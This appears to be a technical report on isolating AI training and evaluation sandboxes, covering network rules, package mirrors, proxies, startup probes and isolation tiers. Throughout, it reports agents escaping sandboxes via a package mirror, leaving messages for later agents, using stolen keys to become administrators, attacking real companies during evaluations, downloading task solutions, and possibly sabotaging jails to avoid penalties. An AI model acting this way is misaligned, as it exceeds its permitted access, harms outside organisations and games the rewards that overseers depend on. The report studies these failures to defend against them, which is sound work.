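The channel also persisted between jobs. On 19 July an agent running a different model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in the mirror's cache, and used them to make itself an administrator. SLSA forbids a build from leaving behind anything that affects a later one, and this case illustrates why. Deleting every sandbox after its episode does not satisfy that rule if the sandboxes can store data in a service that outlasts them.

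The mirror also supplied container images, and the agents' attempt to tamper with these was closer to the attacks on software builds. On 9 July an agent began an attack that made the mirror store the agent's chosen image under the name of a trusted one. The attack was meant to get the evaluation system to start that image as its target, which would have made the task easy. OpenAI found no sign that any workload ran the substitute. A system that requested the image by digest should have rejected the substitute.

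The same package mirror was the route out of the sandbox. A mirror has to reach the internet to fetch packages, so a sandbox that can choose what the mirror fetches has some internet access, regardless of the rules on its direct connections. How much access it has depends on how strictly the mirror limits the addresses it fetches from, and flaws in the mirror's software can weaken those limits. OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws in the mirror within three months. The mirror therefore belongs in the trusted base, along with the trainer and the grader.

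A safer design would follow SLSA 0.1's rule for hermetic builds, which is to fetch the inputs first and then close the network. Training could use a read-only package store, filled in advance and disconnected from the internet while episodes run. That would have removed this route, and also the message board if agents had no way to change the store. The drawback is that agents can install only the packages already in the store, which suits a bug fix in a known repository better than an open-ended task. OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes in July and has since introduced stricter network rules and required virtual machines for high-risk code.

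The shared credential resembles the secrets in the Codecov attack, which every program in a build job could read. OpenAI's credential was meant only for installing packages, so it probably looked harmless. It became dangerous because the service that accepted it had a flaw.

### Missing inputs

The agents of 8 and 12 May turned to the mirror because their tasks referred to files that their sandboxes could not reach. When a software build lacks a file, it stops with an error and an engineer adds the file. A policy can keep going. It has been rewarded for finishing tasks, often after a long struggle with broken tools, so it may treat the missing file as another obstacle to work around.

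These were ordinary task-preparation mistakes of the kind a hermetic build exposes immediately, and Sandman's preflight check would probably have caught both. The reference solution to the spreadsheet task, for example, would have failed because it also needed the Google Drive files. The test has to start from the inputs that the policy receives, because a check that only compared a stored answer with the grader's expected values would have missed the problem.

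ExploitGym's tasks are harder to check because they may have no known solution. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw, but proving which ones is difficult. Developers could still set aside tasks that no model has solved, or limit how long an agent may work on them, but an evaluation meant to find the limits of a model's ability needs some tasks that the model cannot solve.

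OpenAI is also extending its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An agent with an impossible task would then have a way to earn reward without leaving its sandbox. However, a policy may learn to declare difficult tasks broken. Developers could limit this by including tasks they already know to be broken or solvable, and giving no credit for false reports.

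### Rebuilding the mirror without retraining the model

After a compromise, a software company normally rebuilds the affected machine from clean sources, replaces the credentials and closes the flaw. OpenAI did all of this between 5 and 7 July. These steps might have been enough for an ordinary build server, at least against that attacker, because build scripts, unlike a model in training, do not learn from a break-in.

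The agents that returned on 7 July, including those that created the new message board, were copies of a model whose training had overlapped with the first board. OpenAI thinks that this earlier experience probably made the idea more obvious to them. Any habit that training had reinforced remained in the model's weights after the rebuild erased the messages.

The evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive. According to METR, the agent that started the main board in July was looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task when it noticed that it could create folders, and it took seven hours to think of using them for messages. An agent without such training might have made the same discovery. Running a version of the model from before May in the same rebuilt environment would help show whether the training made the difference, but OpenAI has not reported such a test.

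OpenAI later treated the model as part of what had been compromised. By 23 July it had shut down the workloads using that family of models and locked away the weights, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of Internal Model 1 and the models derived from it, much as a software company withdraws a bad release and every product that includes it. Replacing a model takes more work than rebuilding software, because the developer has to find a version from before the behaviour began, correct the tasks that rewarded the behaviour and train again from that version. Finding it requires having kept the earlier weights and records of what each episode did.

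## Network isolation that was declared but not in force, January to October 2026

OpenAI's sandboxes had a network block, and the agents found a way around it. Other developers discovered in 2026 that nothing enforced the isolation they relied on, although a prompt or a label described the sandbox as isolated. The best-documented cases come from evaluations, though two developers found similar faults in the systems they use for training.

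### Evaluations with an open connection

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that six of the 141,006 runs reviewed had led to break-ins at three real organisations. In each of the six, the model was playing capture the flag, an exercise in which it must break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden string. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where they could look. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, supplied the environments. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were connected to the internet without either company knowing.

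In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company whose domain had the same name. It broke in, took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it, including a security company's malware scanner, and the model used credentials from the scanner to get further into that company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. None of the models had to escape a sandbox, and they exploited basic flaws such as weak passwords.

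The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and Anthropic began its review on 23 July. The two organisations it was able to contact had noticed nothing. Rep. Casar's office objected in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic later explained that the AI agent it had used to find runs with possible internet access had missed some. In August, staff found a fourth incident among the missed runs. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

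Two more of Irregular's customers disclosed similar cases in early August. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models, which also believed they had no internet access, had exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. Reuters (2026) reported that one of Meta's models had hacked another company and that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann quotes a source who said that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it changed the hacked company's internal systems. The UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by models in the same weeks, but it had given them internet access on purpose, so those cases did not involve a missing network block.

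Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the incidents its customers disclosed to a single scenario, in which the invented company name matched a little-known real domain. Staff had checked the name and missed the match. The match explains why the models attacked that company, but not why they could reach it. Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different scenarios, so the network connection was open in more than the scenario with the matching name.

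Irregular also found the break-ins hard to detect because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of turns. They did not stand out in logs full of attacks that the exercise called for. But the open connection that allowed them was there from the start of the run, so a single attempt to reach an outside address before the exercise began would have revealed it.

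### Telling a model that it has no internet access

Anthropic at first thought it arguably reasonable that the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It withdrew that view in its later assessment because the models had seen considerable evidence that the internet was real. Researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from several points with clearer evidence that the internet was real, and the model stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

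Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) asks evaluators to phrase limits as instructions. If the network block fails, "You should not access the internet" still applies, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat whatever it reaches as simulated. The experiments with Opus 4.7 suggest that clearer limits would help, but those with Mythos 5 suggest that they would not be enough.

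### Why training sandboxes share the weakness

All of these incidents happened in evaluations, and some evidence suggests that training at Anthropic produced nothing comparable. The company extended its search to about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning environments. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This makes a similar break-in during training unlikely, but it doesn't show how many training sandboxes had an open connection that caused no serious harm.

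Training depends on the same kind of configuration. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of each environment. When it checked its internal evaluations, it found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox. During a month-long freeze that began in April, it had already flagged more than 10% of its production reinforcement learning environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these had the wrong network settings. After the July disclosures, it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a monitor for them.

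An open network connection can harm training even if no one breaks in, because a policy can learn to download the solutions to its tasks. The developer may not suspect this, because the configuration is set to block network access.

### A label without a rule and a jail that never started

Amazon's Sandman service labels the sandboxes that should have no outbound access. Yan and colleagues ran a check with six of these sandboxes, and all six reached the internet. Only a patched version of the component that creates sandboxes installed the network rules, and the check did not use that version. The six were not part of a training run, and the 2,540 sandboxes already running with the same label did have the rules. However, a count of isolated sandboxes based on labels would have wrongly included the six, for a total of 2,546.

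The six sandboxes were running Sandman's preflight check, so a false label could also have misled the developers about their tasks. A reference patch whose tests need the network would have passed the check, then failed in a training run that really blocked the network.

Protection can also be missing from a backup route. In one of Amazon's experiments, sandboxes for grading normally came from a shared pool and accepted commands only with a secret token. When the pool returned an error, the trainer created a sandbox directly, without the token. This happened in 2,361 gradings, or 4.3% of the total. Testing only sandboxes from the pool would not have revealed the problem.

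At General Reasoning, the missing protection was a jail, a second layer of confinement inside the sandbox, rather than a network rule. The grader was supposed to run the policy's finished programs in this jail. The sandbox itself was sound, but it ran under gVisor with few privileges, and the tool that creates the jail could not start under those conditions. Zarov and colleagues explain that the grader silently ran the program as administrator instead, with access to the whole file system.

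In each of these cases, the developers had written the protection and had reason to think it was working. The same was true of the git clean-up. Liu and colleagues discovered after 240 training steps that it had never run.

### Refusing to continue without the protection

A system fails open if it continues when a protection is unavailable, as General Reasoning's grader did, and fails closed if it stops. Sandman now labels a sandbox as denied outbound access only if it also installs the rules. A short-lived helper installs them before the command server starts, using network privileges that the policy's container lacks. If the rules are missing, the sandbox doesn't become available. In Amazon's tests, the median time to create a sandbox rose from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds with both outbound and inbound rules, a small delay for a sandbox that lasts several minutes.

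When an environment needs the network only during setup, access must end before the agent starts. General Reasoning's environments switch to a stricter egress policy before the agent's first command. The request to switch returns only when the new rules are in force and the system has closed every connection opened under the old ones. If those connections were not closed, a download or tunnel that began during setup could stay open during the episode. The system enforces the rules outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot edit them.

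General Reasoning's network proxy also has an audit mode, which records what the rules would block but lets everything through. This is useful for trying out a new egress policy. But if an environment were left in audit mode by mistake, its network would be open despite a complete set of rules, and a reviewer who read only the rules might not notice.

### Testing the connection from inside

The most direct test is to try to reach an address that should be blocked from inside the sandbox, before the policy's first action. If the attempt succeeds, the trainer discards the sandbox. The test would have exposed the open connections in Irregular's environments and Amazon's six sandboxes. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify isolation before every evaluation.

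A connection test also doesn't depend on anything the model writes. When Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

The test should cover internal addresses as well as public ones. Cloud providers offer a metadata service, an address from which a machine can fetch its settings and temporary credentials. On Amazon's cluster, sandboxes without outbound rules could obtain tokens from this service, and the first two of the four training campaigns ran without those rules. Yan and colleagues deliberately did not test whether a sandbox could then get credentials. Outbound rules now block the service for Sandman's software-engineering tasks, but other workloads without them are still exposed. A probe that tried only a public website would miss a sandbox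 that could reach the metadata service and nothing else. Internal addresses also matter in setups like Liu and colleagues', where sandboxes run on the same machine that trains the model.

Sandman makes a broader comparison before it grades a patch. A probe inside the grading sandbox measures eight conditions and compares them with the declared ones:

- outbound network access
- which processor cores the sandbox may use
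- how much processor time it may use
- the memory limit
- the user account
- the time limit for tests
- the seed for Python's hash function
- the time zone

Yan and colleagues tested the probe by declaring the wrong time limit and hash seed on 240 new sandboxes, and it rejected all of them. In 7,514 stored readings, it also found 116 in which the memory limit was 16 gigabytes but the declared limit was 8, or the reverse. They do not report testing it with a false network declaration, so there is less evidence that it would catch the fault that affected the six sandboxes.

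The comparison cannot verify a condition that nobody declared or that the probe cannot read. Amazon's team had already seen an omission cause errors when a job left out the time limit for tests and the command server cut some test runs short at its default of 300 seconds. The probe now refuses to proceed if the time limit is missing, and it should do the same if network access is undeclared.

### What a probe can miss

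A probe tests only the routes someone thought to include. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package mirror their sandboxes were allowed to use, so a test of direct connections could have passed throughout the incident. The result also applies only to the moment of the test, because a later rule change could reopen the network.

Testing outbound connections from a sandbox also doesn't show who can get in. Before Amazon added access tokens, an unrelated container on the same cluster could run commands in sandboxes whose outbound traffic was blocked. Anyone who did this to a grading sandbox could have changed its files and the reward. Yan and colleagues found the problem by connecting from another container.

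To find indirect routes, Anthropic recommends having the model under test examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. The test should run under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. It is too slow to repeat for each of the millions of episodes in a training run, but developers could run it whenever they change the sandbox's design and use the quick probe for every episode. Signing the configuration would not replace either test, because a signature can confirm who wrote a label but not whether the rule behind it is working.

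### When a failed check benefits the policy

General Reasoning considered making its jail compulsory, so that grading would stop with an error whenever the jail failed. Zarov and colleagues rejected this because the policy has administrator rights in the sandbox and could disable the jail. Every attempt at grading would then fail with an error, and the episode would end without a score.

Whether the policy gains from breaking its jail depends on how the trainer handles errors. Under GRPO, a failed attempt gets a negative weighting when others in its group succeed. If the trainer discards episodes that end in an error, a failing attempt that breaks its jail avoids this penalty. Training then discourages only the failures that leave the jail intact, so sabotage becomes relatively more common. Scoring errors as zero would remove this benefit, but it would also penalise attempts that failed because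 of a genuine infrastructure fault.

Zarov and colleagues chose to grade the program even when the jail fails, and to record the failure with the result. This still fails open, but no longer silently. It is defensible because General Reasoning now relies mainly on checks of the source code and the build, and keeps the jail only as an extra precaution. Failing open is harder to defend for a network block, because a connection to an outside system can't be undone the way a grade can be corrected later.

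The objection applies only to protections that the policy can break. A policy cannot interfere with a check that finishes before its first action, so the trainer can safely discard a sandbox that fails and start another. The same is true of a check in a new grading sandbox if it runs before any of the policy's code. Once that code is running, the policy may have caused a protection to fail. Developers can then stop the episode to contain the damage, but they should keep its record and count such failures throughout training. A rising count may mean that the policy is learning to cause them.

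## Network rules for training sandboxes since July 2026

A startup test can confirm that a sandbox's network rules are being enforced, but not that they are the right rules. Before July 2026, OpenAI believed it was enough to block a sandbox's direct internet access and provide a package mirror. It wanted to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic, keep models away from prohibited destinations, and know which model had made each request. It also wanted models to be able to install software. A mirror seemed to meet all these aims because the sandbox connected only to a server that OpenAI ran.

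This belief depended on the mirror supplying packages and nothing else. OpenAI's agents disproved it when they used the mirror to reach the internet. Even a mirror that works as intended can reveal a task's solution, because open-source projects publish their fixes in later releases. Newer designs therefore control what a sandbox may request as well as which machines it may contact, and they enforce the rules in more than one place.

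### Filtering by address, by request and at the cluster's edge

The simplest network rule lists permitted addresses. DeepSeek's DSec platform gives each sandbox its own eBPF filter, a small program that runs inside the Linux kernel. The training framework specifies which domains or mirrors a task may use. Huang and colleagues explain that the filter then admits only traffic to the matching IP addresses, ports and protocols. The filter works with any software in the sandbox, and DSec can change the list during an episode.

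IP addresses reveal little about what a connection is for, and they also change. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which describes a system for restricting coding agents, points out that installing a package looks the same as sending stolen data to an attacker, because both are encrypted connections to some address on port 443. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the cluster manager Kubernetes, therefore recommends rules based on domain names.

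Rules based on domain names are still coarse, since a rule that allows GitHub allows every repository on it. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a benchmark system in which each task lists the domains its agent may reach. A proxy checks each connection against the list and rejects a permitted name that leads to an internal address. It cannot inspect what a connection carries, so it cannot limit the agent to part of a permitted domain.

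General Reasoning's proxy reads each request and can filter it by host, path and HTTP method, such as GET for downloading or POST for sending. An egress policy can therefore allow downloads from a package registry but refuse uploads, or block the pages of a single project. Zarov and colleagues also made the proxy answer a forbidden request immediately with an error that gives the reason, so that an installer fails instead of hanging.

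The proxy has to decrypt the connection to read the path. Programs normally accept an encrypted connection only if an authority they trust has vouched for the server. The operator adds its own authority to the sandbox's trusted list so that the proxy can stand in for the real server, inspect the request and pass it on. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers of the Beam model's sandboxes had to add their authority to the operating system's list and to the separate lists of particular programming-language runtimes, and also had to configure the common package managers. A program that trusts only its own built-in list would still reject the proxy, so a correct solution that used such a program could fail.

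Another set of network rules applies outside both the sandbox and the proxy. General Reasoning has separate rules in Kubernetes, and OpenAI now requires independent controls at the sandbox and at the cluster for high-risk code. The outer layer proved useful in the July incident, when an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox but OpenAI's outbound controls still blocked it from connecting directly to the internet.

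The proxy also needs an outer layer of protection, because an agent can attack the proxy itself. *Who Grades the Agent?* describes a design in which firewall rules on the host machine prevent the proxy from reaching private addresses even if an attacker has taken it over. But if every layer makes the same mistake, such as permitting connections to a vulnerable mirror, an agent can pass through all of them, as OpenAI's agents did.

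### Why proxy settings contain nothing

Programs usually get their proxy settings from environment variables or a configuration file inside the sandbox, where the policy can read and remove them. Liu and colleagues describe these settings as "connectivity, not containment". They direct software that uses them to the permitted route, but a program that ignores them will try to connect directly, and only a block outside the program's control can stop it.

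Liu and colleagues' sandboxes block direct outbound traffic by default and allow connections only to a tunnel to the trainer and a package proxy that requires authentication. If the policy deletes its proxy settings, it loses access to packages and gains no other network access.

Rules built into an agent's tools have the same weakness. *VulnBump* (2026), a benchmark in which agents replace vulnerable dependencies, blocks GitHub at the network level for most projects. Two projects fetch files from GitHub during setup, so the benchmark exempts them from the block and relies on rules in Claude Code's web-browsing tool instead. Those rules don't cover commands the agent runs in its shell.

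The policy must also be unable to change the rule. Davidovich and colleagues use a firewall rule that applies to the agent's user account and to any program it starts. This is reasonable in their test because the agent has no administrator rights. General Reasoning gives its policy those rights, so it keeps its rules outside the sandbox.

Amazon's Sandman service takes an intermediate approach, applying its rules inside the sandbox's own network space. The policy runs as administrator there but lacks the privilege needed to edit the rules. Sandman's account doesn't have permission to create rules for the whole cluster, and this approach doesn't need it. However, the sandbox shares its kernel with other containers on the machine, so a kernel flaw that gave the policy more privileges could defeat both the sandbox and its network rules.

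The choice of sandbox can also limit the choice of filter. Yan and colleagues note that gVisor, an alternative to ordinary containers, only partly supports the packet filter Sandman uses. A team that moved to gVisor for stronger isolation might therefore have to replace its network rules. Beam's developers avoided this problem by processing each sandbox's traffic in a separate component, which works the same way with gVisor and microVMs.

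### Connections into the sandbox

Outbound rules don't block incoming commands, and an unrelated container could once send commands to Sandman's command servers. Each sandbox now has its own secret token, which a caller must supply with every request except a health check. A network rule also allows only the trainer's containers and the machine that hosts the sandbox to reach these servers. Amazon can't determine whether anyone sent unauthorized commands before these protections were added, because Sandman kept no log of requests.

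The same rule protects episodes from one another. Agents on DSec have scanned ports and services looking for mirrors they could reach. If such a scan found another sandbox's command server, and that server accepted any caller, one episode could alter another's files and reward.

Inbound and outbound rules together add about 1.5 seconds to creating a single sandbox, but they slowed a large burst by a smaller proportion. Delivering 10,000 working sandboxes took 315 seconds in one test with both sets of rules, and between 237 and 282 seconds in three tests without them.

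### Answers in permitted registries

After General Reasoning had removed later git history from its OpenSWE tasks, Zarov and colleagues audited 66 episodes. In 24 of them, the policy downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those episodes earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. With a gap this wide, training would probably soon make downloading the fix the policy's usual method. In SWE-rebench V2, another set of tasks, 11 of the 19 perfect scores came from downloads.

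Blocking GitHub closes the most obvious source, but package registries hold much of the same code. Go's tools download libraries from a public server called the module proxy, which can supply any later commit of a public repository, even one that was never in an official release. The proxy also serves forks, which are copies of a project under other owners' names. A task that blocks GitHub but permits the Go proxy can therefore still expose the fix.

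DeepSeek observed the same behaviour. Agents on DSec used Go proxies to get code hosted on GitHub, and installed newer package releases to find working versions of the code they were supposed to write. An address filter that permits the registry cannot prevent this, because the forbidden package comes from the same server as the legitimate ones.

General Reasoning has ready-made rule sets for common registries, including those for Python, JavaScript, Go and Rust. For a Go task, it puts rules that deny the task's own project and its forks ahead of the general rule that allows Go packages. For machine-learning tasks, it allows Python packages and model downloads but denies datasets from Hugging Face.

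Listing forbidden sources is harder than listing permitted ones. *VulnBump* blocks GitHub and three services that distribute copies of GitHub files, but leaves most of the web open so that agents can read changelogs and migration guides. Agents can therefore still reach any other site that has a copy of the fix. Allowlists can also be permissive. Davidovich and colleagues allow only 205 domains, but at least 12 of those belong to GitHub. They use the list to test how agents cope with restrictions, and a developer who reused it for bug-fixing tasks would leave many of the fixes accessible.

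Rules therefore have to fit the task as well as the registry. Nobody can write rules for thousands of tasks by hand, but a developer could generate most of them from information already in the task, such as the project's name, its package names and the date of the fix. Forks and renamed copies of the project would need a separate search.

### Separate rules for setup, work and grading

Setup often needs wider network access than the model does, because it may involve cloning a repository or downloading a large model. General Reasoning meets this need by switching to a stricter egress policy before the model's first command, and DSec can likewise change its address lists between stages. A similar switch might have made the two exemptions in *VulnBump* unnecessary, if the exempted projects need GitHub only during setup.

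Grading may need another set of rules. On SWE-bench Pro, Liu and colleagues block the network while the agent works, then let the grader fetch dependencies through a proxy. This lets them grade projects whose tests need extra packages. But the tests also run the policy's code, which could use the same access to fetch part of a solution. It is safer for the trainer to install the packages first and close the connection before any of the policy's code runs.

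### An illustration: rules for a Python repair task

Suppose the policy has to fix a bug in an imaginary Python library called ledgerkit. It may install other packages from PyPI. Python's installer first reads a package's index page and then downloads a file from a separate server. The following list is a made-up example in the style of General Reasoning's rules. The proxy applies the first rule that matches a request.

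| Rule | Decision | Method | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deny | Any | The index page for ledgerkit |
| 2 | Deny | Any | Any file on PyPI's file server whose name begins with "ledgerkit-" |
| 3 | Allow | GET | Any index page on PyPI |
| 4 | Allow | GET | Any package on PyPI's file server |
| 5 | Deny | Any | Everything else |

The next table applies these rules to five requests.

| Request | Matching rule | Result |
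|---|---|---|
| Read the index page for NumPy, a common mathematics library | 3 | Allowed, as intended |
| Download the ledgerkit release that contains the fix | 2 | Denied |
| Download the fix from GitHub | 5 | Denied |
| Upload a new package to PyPI | 5 | Denied, because no rule permits uploads |
| Download a later package that includes a copy of the repaired ledgerkit code | 4 | Allowed, although it contains the answer |

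The order of the rules matters because the proxy would allow the second request if rule 4 came before rule 2. Rule 2 is needed even though rule 1 hides the index page, because the policy could find a file's address elsewhere, for example in a project's lock file. An address filter that permitted PyPI's servers would have let through the second request as well as the first and fifth.

The last request gets past the proxy's rules because ledgerkit doesn't appear in its host, path or method. The developer could add a rule for the package containing the copy after discovering it, but other packages may contain copies too. A date limit would work better here, because a package published before the fix cannot contain it.

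### OpenAI's revised rules

In early July, OpenAI repaired its mirror and limited the requests that agents could make. Under rules it published in August, OpenAI is restricting outbound access across its research clusters to a small set of approved destinations, and limiting indirect routes through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links.

The strictest rule applies to high-risk or untrusted workloads. Technical controls must block their direct and "transitive" internet access, meaning access through another service that can reach the internet. For specific workflows that need web content, these workloads may use a service that supplies cached pages. Other research workloads may also use this service, including to fetch live pages, with case-by-case approval.

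Network gateways and independent firewalls enforce these limits. Further controls are meant to prevent a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network boundary. Several detection systems monitor for intrusions, data leaving the network and unusual traffic volumes on the approved connections.

The ban on transitive access would rule out a mirror like the one in the July incident. Checking compliance requires tracing the connections of every service that a sandbox can use, and of every service behind those.

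An agent's connection to its model can also become an indirect route around the network rules. *Who Grades the Agent?* describes a benchmark in which the agent sends requests to a commercial model provider. The provider may also offer file storage, where one run could leave data for another, and web search, which bypasses the local proxy because it runs on the provider's machines. The benchmark sends the agent's requests through a relay that by default forwards only requests for model output. The relay adds the credentials for the provider, so the agent never has them.

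The August rules also depend on which workloads count as high-risk. In May, the agents that first misused OpenAI's mirror were completing a spreadsheet and looking for a protein database file. If the strictest rule applied only to cybersecurity tasks, it would not have covered them.

OpenAI's later rule depends on the model instead of the task. On 23 October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company would no longer let frontier models access the internet during training. The rule should also cover ordinary office and research tasks. It could allow a store of previously saved pages, but not fetching live ones.

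In addition to network rules, OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The article adds that the July incident showed isolated environments were not enough to contain highly capable models. That conclusion is fair, but much of the failure came from a connection that OpenAI had deliberately left open.

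### Whether training needs a package mirror

The argument against a mirror is that many tasks don't need one. When a developer already has a working solution, its dependencies are known, so the developer can install them in the image and block the network. Amazon took this approach in two training campaigns, which comprised 74 runs on bug-fixing tasks, and blocked outbound traffic from every sandbox. Few tasks are lost this way, since blocking the network changed few of the grades in Sandman's test of reference patches.

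AI developers have given two main reasons for allowing some network access. The first is that setup has to download code and packages, which justifies a connection during setup but not during the episode. The second is that some tasks involve finding packages or browsing the web. OpenAI gave the second reason for its original design, and Zarov and colleagues argue that a blocked network limits what a model can do.

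The second, stronger reason is that models may be worse at finding and installing missing libraries in real use if they never have to do so in training. In *VulnBump*'s tasks, the agent has to choose a safe version of a dependency, and installing that version beforehand would give away part of the answer. But while these tasks need a choice of packages, the packages don't have to come from the live internet.

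A dated snapshot can provide that choice. It is a copy of a registry, or of the part the tasks need, from a particular day. Beam's network rules can send package requests to a chosen snapshot or to an internal mirror. The table compares a snapshot with the alternatives.

| | No network, packages preinstalled | Read-only dated snapshot | Live filtered mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages available | Only those in the image | Those in the store, published by the chosen date | Nearly all current packages |
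| Answers within reach | Any left in the image | Few, if the date is before the fix | Later releases, forks and copies that no rule blocks |
| Route to the internet | None | None, if the store has no outbound connection | Possible through a flaw in the mirror |
| Messages between sandboxes | None through packages | None, if sandboxes cannot change the store | Possible through stored files or requests |
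| Main upkeep | Rebuilding images when a package is missing | Choosing dates and storing packages | Updating rules, fixing flaws and preventing outages |
| Most suitable tasks | Bug fixes in known repositories | Tasks that include choosing dependencies | Tasks that need packages nobody can predict |

A snapshot also makes rewards more consistent because every attempt at a task uses the same package versions, whereas a live registry may change between attempts. A live service can also fail during training. Huang and colleagues warn that an outage in a package mirror can make agents fail tasks and so corrupt their rewards. DeepSeek runs several copies of such services behind a shared address, and its network switches redirect traffic within seconds if one copy fails.

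For a task like those in *VulnBump*, the snapshot's date must be late enough to include the repaired dependency. A snapshot can also preserve malicious packages that the registry has since removed. A copy of the JavaScript registry made on 11 May 2026, during the TanStack attack, might have included the infected versions. Blocking the sandbox's other connections would limit the harm, but the developer should still check the snapshot against lists of known malicious releases.

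Whether the packages come from a snapshot or a live mirror, the incident at OpenAI suggests four precautions for the server that supplies them:

- **Read-only access.** Sandboxes should be able to download packages but not add, rename or delete anything. Developers should add packages through a separate service that sandboxes cannot reach.
- **Separate credentials.** Each sandbox should have its own credential, which expires with the episode. Beam's system attaches the sandbox's identity to every permitted connection and records its requests, so investigators can trace suspicious traffic to one episode.
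- **No fetching on request.** Developers should fill the store before training starts, and a request for a missing package should return an error, so that no request makes the server contact the internet or changes what it stores.
- **An outside firewall.** Rules on another machine should block the server's own connections, in case its software has a flaw.

A live mirror cannot follow the third precaution, because it has to fetch packages as sandboxes request them. Restricting it to the official registries reduces the risk, but if the mirror's own software enforces that restriction, a flaw in the software could still defeat it. The firewall also has to allow those registries, which may contain the answers.

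Developers could use a check like Sandman's preflight test to decide which network rules each task needs. They would run each reference solution without a network, then with a snapshot if that failed, and use a live mirror only if both attempts failed. A reference solution may need fewer packages than other valid approaches, so this test would sometimes lead to rules that are too strict. Developers could find those cases by recording which packages the policy requests and fails to get. They could then add the legitimate ones to the image or the snapshot before the next run.

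## Isolation tiers for training sandboxes since July 2026

Closing a sandbox's network does not isolate it from the machine it runs on, which also hosts other sandboxes, sometimes thousands of them. A policy that breaks out of its sandbox may be able to read the other sandboxes' files, use credentials stored on the machine, or find a network connection that its sandbox's rules denied. Even without escaping, a policy can run a command that crashes the machine and ends every episode running there.

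The kinds of sandbox available to developers differ mainly in how much of the machine the policy's commands can touch. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and hardware.

### What a sandbox shares with its neighbours

A reused function worker offers the least separation. DeepSeek starts these containers in advance and gives them one short job after another, such as compiling a program or running a solution to a programming puzzle. Each job shares a kernel with its neighbours. It may also find files or processes from earlier jobs, because Huang and colleagues explain that DSec cleans up between jobs only on a best-effort basis.

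An ordinary container has its own view of files, processes and the network, but all the containers on a machine share the same kernel. A kernel flaw can let one container take control of the others or crash them all.

gVisor adds a layer between the container and that kernel. It is a program that acts as a kernel for the container, handling most requests itself and passing only a limited set to the host's kernel. This leaves an attacker with much less of the host's kernel to exploit. The drawback is that gVisor doesn't support everything Linux does, so some software fails.

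A microVM runs its own Linux kernel on virtual hardware. It shares the physical machine and the hypervisor, the software that divides a machine into virtual ones. A full virtual machine also shares both, but it can run a complete commercial operating system, including Android or a graphical desktop. It costs more than a microVM because of this compatibility, not because it isolates better.

A separate cluster has its own machines, control plane and credentials. A policy that took over every machine in the cluster would still need a connection to reach anything outside it.

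Huang and colleagues rate DSec's four backends from zero to three dots. The table shows these ratings as numbers and adds the two tiers that their comparison leaves out.

| Tier | Shared with other workloads | Isolation | Overhead | DSec's typical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reused function worker | Kernel, and possibly leftovers from earlier jobs | 0 | 0 | Programming puzzles, GPU code |
| Container | Kernel | 2 | 1 | Software engineering, tool use |
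| Container with gVisor | gVisor's limited access to the host's kernel | Not rated | Not rated | None listed |
| MicroVM | Hypervisor and hardware | 3 | 2 | Security tasks, computer use |
| Full virtual machine | Hypervisor and hardware | 3 | 3 | Commercial operating systems, graphics |
| Separate cluster | Only deliberate connections | Not rated | Not rated | None listed |

DeepSeek runs DSec's containers and function workers inside larger virtual machines, which makes the containers better protected than containers alone would be. A policy that compromised a virtual machine's kernel would control that virtual machine and the containers in it, but not the physical machine.

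### The cost of a separate kernel

DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine without trouble. At peak, one DSec unit holds about 380,000 sandboxes. At those densities, the unit would need about 119 machines if every sandbox were a container (380,000 ÷ 3,200), or about 475 if every one were a microVM (380,000 ÷ 800).

A unit has about 160 machines, too few to give every sandbox its own kernel at that density. If 44,000 of the 380,000 sandboxes were microVMs, they would fill 55 machines, and the remaining 336,000 containers would fill the other 105. This estimate excludes the cloud machines that DeepSeek rents at busy times.

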